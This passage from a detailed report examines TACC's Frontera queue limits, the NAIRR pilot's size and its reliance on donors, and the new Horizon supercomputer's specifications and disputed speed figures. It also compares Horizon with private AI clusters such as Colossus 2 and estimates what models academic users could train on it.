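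Stanzione replied that removing the wait would cost too much. TACC's four largest systems receive 477 jobs an hour, and each can run for up to 48 hours, so TACC would have to run about 23,000 jobs at once. He estimated that this would take 80,000 servers and $2 billion in hardware. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every job runs for the full 48 hours. TACC already gets through its work with about 20,000 servers, and moderate spare capacity would probably shorten the waits a lot. But it would also raise the cost of each hour used, making TACC compare less favorably with the cloud.

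Users also complain about the 48-hour limit itself. It is especially inconvenient for AI training, which can take weeks. Researchers can save the network's weights before time runs out and continue in another job, but each new job may have to wait in the queue. Training GPT-3 on the RTX nodes would take at least 189 consecutive jobs. Stanzione replied that doubling the limit would double the number of servers needed to keep waits short. The limit is probably tolerable for most academic experiments, since researchers can submit short training runs as separate jobs.

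It is less clear whether the time goes to people who lack other means. Frontera's reviewers considered what other computers an applicant could use, and the pilot's reviewers also consider need. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, used the pilot to teach machine learning to undergraduates. But the pilot also gave 5,000 hours on Lonestar6 to David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. His project may well have deserved the time, but he could probably have found it elsewhere more easily than most applicants. Reviewers who look for experience and careful measurements will tend to favour established groups, although startup projects give newcomers a way to get both.

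CSET mainly doubted that the pilot was large enough. It calculated that all the computing the pilot had allocated by mid-2024 came to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which would have been enough to train GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, if a single project had received all of it. Meta planned to have more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, about 70 times the pilot's total capacity. CSET still called the pilot a significant first step, partly because it can support research that companies neglect. Projects such as Utah's tests of compressed models can make good use of 20,000 hours because they don't require training a large model from scratch. Shared machines are therefore much more useful for studying and adapting models than for building ones that rival those of the leading companies.

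The pilot also depends partly on donors, who can stop giving. In January 2026 the catalogue listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". ALCF, Argonne's computing facility, warns researchers on its *NAIRR Program* page that resources may leave the pilot once projects have taken up the available contributions. Donors also sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants who want only government machines can ask that donors not see their applications, but researchers who need credits from OpenAI or Anthropic to study those companies' models can't use this option.

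The public machines, though, matter more for raw computing than the donations may suggest. NSF says Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave one million H100 GPU-hours. That equals about 114 H100s running for a year, or 8% of what the public machines' 1,360 H100-class chips could supply in that time, though those machines also have other users.

The new money won't do much to reduce this dependence. The $35 million for the operations centre pays for running the programme, not for hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that, as of September 2025, Congress had not authorized a full-scale version of the programme. The NSF has also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, meant to widen access to computing. Horizon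 could add far more capacity than any donation so far. Stanzione said in September 2026 that the facility it belongs to would provide computing that NAIRR users need, but he didn't say how much time on Horizon they would get.

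## Horizon and the scale of private AI clusters

Horizon is the first machine of the NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility (LCCF), which TACC leads. The NSF bought Frontera as a single machine, but with the LCCF it is paying for a hall, staff and software that should outlast any one computer. TACC describes the facility as a project for the next decade and plans to put later systems in the same building.

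Katie Antypas, an adviser at the NSF, put the investment in Horizon at over $400 million, TACC reported. The budget is $457 million including rent for the hall and other running costs, according to The Next Platform's *TACC’s “Horizon” Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science* (2025). The Texas Legislature added $20 million for AI hardware, according to UT News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*.

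Four other centres take part. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois studies how scientific programs can use new AI chips, and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center keeps a second copy of published data. The San Diego Supercomputer Center tests ways to run trained neural networks inside larger scientific calculations. The Atlanta University Center, a group of historically Black colleges, works to bring more people into data science.

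### What TACC has installed

Horizon's 4,000 GPUs opened to early users on 17 November 2026. They are NVIDIA Blackwells, the generation after the H100, and each has about 200 GB of memory, twelve times as much as Frontera's RTX cards. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 1,000 nodes with four GPUs and two Arm processors each. Each node has two 800-gigabit-per-second network connections, or 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, nearly 30 times what an RTX card had. The second part of the machine, due in early 2027, will have 4,752 nodes with two 88-core NVIDIA Vera processors each and no GPUs.

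Horizon uses too much power for Frontera's data center. A rack of its GPUs draws about 215 kilowatts, and a rack of its CPUs will draw over 100. Stanzione estimates that the whole machine will draw about 13 megawatts, twice Frontera's peak. TACC therefore rents a hall from Sabey Data Centers in Round Rock, just north of Austin.

TACC had planned to start production in spring 2026. In *Horizon*, an August talk, Stanzione (2026) described months of trouble with parts. Fitting cooling doors to 28 racks took ten weeks, and TACC had to rent chillers to cover shortages. The price of memory for the CPU nodes rose from $9.5 million to $95 million in eight months. He blamed demand from the largest cloud companies, and said Horizon had needed its contingency budget, the first the NSF had allowed on a TACC project.

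Horizon entered the TOP500 at number 24 in November 2026, with 132 petaflops on HPL from its GPUs alone, making it the fastest machine at any US university. Texas A&M University had held that position for the previous five months, although Yarbrough writes that TACC "continues" to hold it. Texas A&M's VISION system was 66th in June 2026, 24 places above Frontera, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026). Horizon is nearly four times as fast as VISION, which scored 34.8 petaflops. The core count in VISION's TOP500 entry is consistent with 760 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, in 95 servers with eight each.

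### How much faster than Frontera?

When it announced the LCCF, the NSF promised that Horizon would be ten times as fast as Frontera for simulation and more than a hundred times as fast for AI. TACC still uses both figures in its publicity. The simulation figure doesn't match the usual measures of double-precision speed.

| Measure | Frontera | Horizon | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL score (Horizon's GPUs only) | 23.5 petaflops | 132 petaflops | 5.6 |
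| Announced peak | 38.75 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 4.6 |
| Peak calculated from the user guide | 38.75 petaflops | 222 petaflops | 5.7 |
| The same, with emulation on the GPUs | 38.75 petaflops | 350 petaflops | 9.0 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 2.4 petabytes/s | 43 petabytes/s | 18 |

Horizon's announced peak has fallen several times. The Next Platform had expected 400 petaflops. Dell Technologies (2025), which supplied the servers, gave 300 petaflops, and so did Stanzione's slides of May 2026. In August he gave a range of 200 to 300, and in November the university announced 180. TACC has published no reason for the change. The slides from May list nearly the same numbers of GPUs and CPU nodes as the current user guide, so the reason can't be that TACC bought a smaller machine.

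Those parts don't add up to 180 petaflops either. The guide lists the GPUs at 160 petaflops and each CPU node at 13 teraflops, for a total of 222 petaflops. The university's figure for the GPUs alone is 140 petaflops, and Horizon's HPL score would be 94% of that, a very high share for a GPU machine. The 140 and 180 may therefore be speeds TACC expects to reach in tests rather than theoretical peaks.

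Emulation brings Horizon's total speed close to ten times Frontera's. With the Ozaki method, a program splits each 64-bit number into several shorter ones, multiplies the pieces on the GPU's fast low-precision circuits, and adds up the results. With enough pieces, the answer is as accurate as ordinary double precision. TACC estimates that this raises the GPUs' speed to about 288 petaflops for multiplying matrices. Adding the CPUs gives 350 petaflops, close to the 360 on TACC's *Horizon* page. But emulation only helps programs that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, which many simulations don't do.

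The NSF's promise probably refers to the speed of real scientific programs. TACC expects these to run 15 to 20 times as fast as on Frontera, and it is using 11 research codes as acceptance tests. That range is plausible because many simulations take longer to fetch data from memory than to calculate with it. Each Blackwell GPU can read about 8 terabytes a second from its memory and each Vera node about 2.4, while a Frontera node could read about 0.28. Horizon's total memory bandwidth is 18 times Frontera's.

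Researchers will get that speedup only if their programs use GPUs well. Feliciano Giustino's group at the University of Texas spent three years adapting its materials physics code and reported a 30-fold speedup on Vista's GPUs. A group that can't adapt its code will have to use the CPU nodes. TACC expects each to be a little over three times as fast as a Frontera node, but there are only 57% as many, so together they will offer about 1.7 times Frontera's capacity.

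The AI multiple holds up better, although the figure behind it is too high for ordinary training. TACC gives Horizon's speed as 20 exaflops at 16 bits, or 5 petaflops per GPU. Like the H100 figure in the Lonestar6 guide, this almost certainly assumes sparsity, meaning half the weights are zero. *Colossus 2* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, provides a check. It counts a chip of this type as about 2.5 H100s, which works out to 5 petaflops at 8 bits. TACC's 8-bit figure for Horizon is 10 petaflops per GPU, twice as much.

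Without sparsity, Horizon reaches about 10 exaflops at 16 bits. That is 92 times the combined peak of Frontera's Xeons and RTX cards, slightly less than the promised hundredfold increase. Horizon's peak is over 300 times that of the RTX nodes alone, so someone who trained networks only on those nodes would gain more. Without sparsity, the speedup from using 16-bit instead of 64-bit numbers on Horizon's GPUs also falls, from 140 times to between 60 and 70 times in ordinary training.

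### Horizon next to private clusters

Horizon's GPUs are equivalent to about 10,100 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, has 110 times as much as Horizon. SpaceX has installed about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs there in little more than a year. Its AI division uses the site, as do Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

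| | H100 equivalents | Multiple of Horizon | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10,100 | 1 | about 13 megawatts, including CPUs |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 820,000 | 81 | 1,037 megawatts |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1.0 million | 99 | 824 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1.11 million | 110 | 946 megawatts |

Epoch AI estimated the private figures from satellite images, permits and company documents. The computing capacities of New Carlisle and Abilene are projections for June and November 2026, respectively, while the power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would be small compared with the roughly hundredfold gap.

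Horizon has about a tenth of the capacity that Colossus 1, SpaceX's previous cluster, had in September 2024. Since then, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, even an ambitious public machine that takes two years to plan and build falls behind the record by a factor of about ten before it opens.

Replacing a machine only every seven years makes this worse. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* summarizes a study of 500 AI supercomputers, most of them private, whose performance doubled every nine months. The study appears to be *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that rate, a machine installed seven years after its predecessor would need to be about 650 times as fast to keep its place. Horizon is 92 times as fast as Frontera for AI, or 312 times if only Frontera's GPUs count.

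Horizon would equal less than 0.1% of the AI hardware that companies had received by late 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts at roughly 15 million H100 equivalents. In August, Stanzione said that NVIDIA had been shipping over a thousand cabinets of Blackwells a week for months. At 72 GPUs per cabinet, that rate would supply all of Horizon's GPUs in about nine hours.

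Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, 78 times Horizon's budget. The real difference is probably larger, because Horizon's budget also covers operating costs and a large CPU system. Stanzione doubts that universities can compete for hardware at all. He said that suppliers put any order under a billion dollars at the back of the queue, and that prices can rise after a university has placed its order. He called this an "existential threat" to academic computing.

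Renting GPUs is no cheaper. By Stanzione's figures, Amazon charges about $10,000 an hour for 1,024 comparable GPUs. At that price, 4,000 GPUs would cost about $340 million a year, three quarters of Horizon's total budget. A large customer could get a discount, but this comparison is better evidence for public ownership of AI hardware than TACC's cloud estimate for the whole centre.

### What Horizon could train

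At 2.5 petaflops per GPU and 35% utilization, Horizon's 4,000 GPUs would do 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second. They could train GPT-3 in about a day, while Frontera's RTX nodes would have needed a year or more. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train would occupy all of Horizon's GPUs for about 11 months. Colossus 2 could train it in three days at the same utilization. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut both times by up to half, but it is harder to keep stable.

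That amount of computing is enough for some of the best current models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replies that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models. He considers 3 × 10^26 for one of them, which would take Horizon nearly three years.

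A site with a hundred times Horizon's capacity does not necessarily train models that need a hundred times as much computing, because a data centre can divide its hardware among many jobs and users, as Epoch AI notes. Companies need much of their hardware to serve customers and to run experiments before a final training run. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of Horizon's whole budget about every four days.

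A university team with all of Horizon for a year would have enough computing time for one such run and almost none left for experiments. It would also need to match Anthropic's training methods, which are mostly secret, because less efficient methods would produce a weaker model from the same 10^26 operations.

TACC is very unlikely to give one team the whole machine. A project with 5% of the GPU time could do about 5.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, an eighteenth of 10^26. That is still a lot for academics, enough to train GPT-3 more than 17 times and more than CSET's estimate of the NAIRR pilot's total allocations by mid-2024.

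Researchers at the University of Texas also have the university's Center for Generative AI, which wants to train large models and release them publicly. The university is dedicating more than 1,000 of its GPUs to the centre. If 1,000 GPUs as fast as Horizon's worked on one model for a year, they could do about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, five times what the 5% project would get, though the centre also has many researchers to serve.

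### One machine for simulation and AI

Stanzione wanted TACC to build "a balanced system for both AI and simulation" rather than a machine only for AI, partly because he expects AI to increase the demand for simulation. In his slides from May, he wrote that he had become convinced that AI agents would lead to more conventional supercomputing. An agent working on a new material, for instance, could start far more simulations than a graduate student has time to set up. Neural networks that imitate simulations also need simulations to train on, as in the cosmology project on Frontera.

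Companies are also unlikely to provide double-precision scientific computing. TACC chose a version of Blackwell that still has fast double-precision arithmetic. The newer B300 is about a fortieth as fast in double precision, according to The Next Platform, which calls it a very bad choice for a scientific computing centre. About three quarters of the GPUs in Colossus 2 are B300s, so the site is only about 20 times as fast as Horizon in native double precision, although it is 110 times as fast for AI.

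A machine built for both purposes isn't the best one for either. Horizon's CPU racks will draw more than 6.6 megawatts, enough for about 4,400 more GPUs, which would more than double its AI capacity. Memory for the CPU nodes ended up costing $95 million. At the price Stanzione gave for a four-GPU node, about $120,000, that would buy nearly 800 nodes, with about 3,200 GPUs.

The GPU nodes are also a compromise. Fast direct links join 72 GPUs in the cabinets that cloud companies use, but only the four in each node on Horizon. Data going to another node travels over the network at about an eighteenth of the speed. This matters little for models that fit in one node's 800 GB of GPU memory, but it can slow the largest ones considerably. The GPUs also devote circuits to low-precision arithmetic that many simulation programs can't use, even with emulation.

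If the aim is to rival private clusters, Stanzione has the better argument, because Horizon couldn't do that even if GPUs replaced its CPUs. With 8,400 GPUs it would have less than 2% of the AI capacity of Colossus 2, and scientists whose programs need CPUs would lose their largest machine. But most academics who apply for GPU time aren't trying to rival Claude and only want enough hours for their experiments. Twice as many GPUs would let TACC approve about twice as many hours. The case for balancing CPUs and GPUs therefore depends on how demand divides between their users. On Frontera, simulation projects received most of the large awards, but GPU users got a much smaller share of the time they requested.
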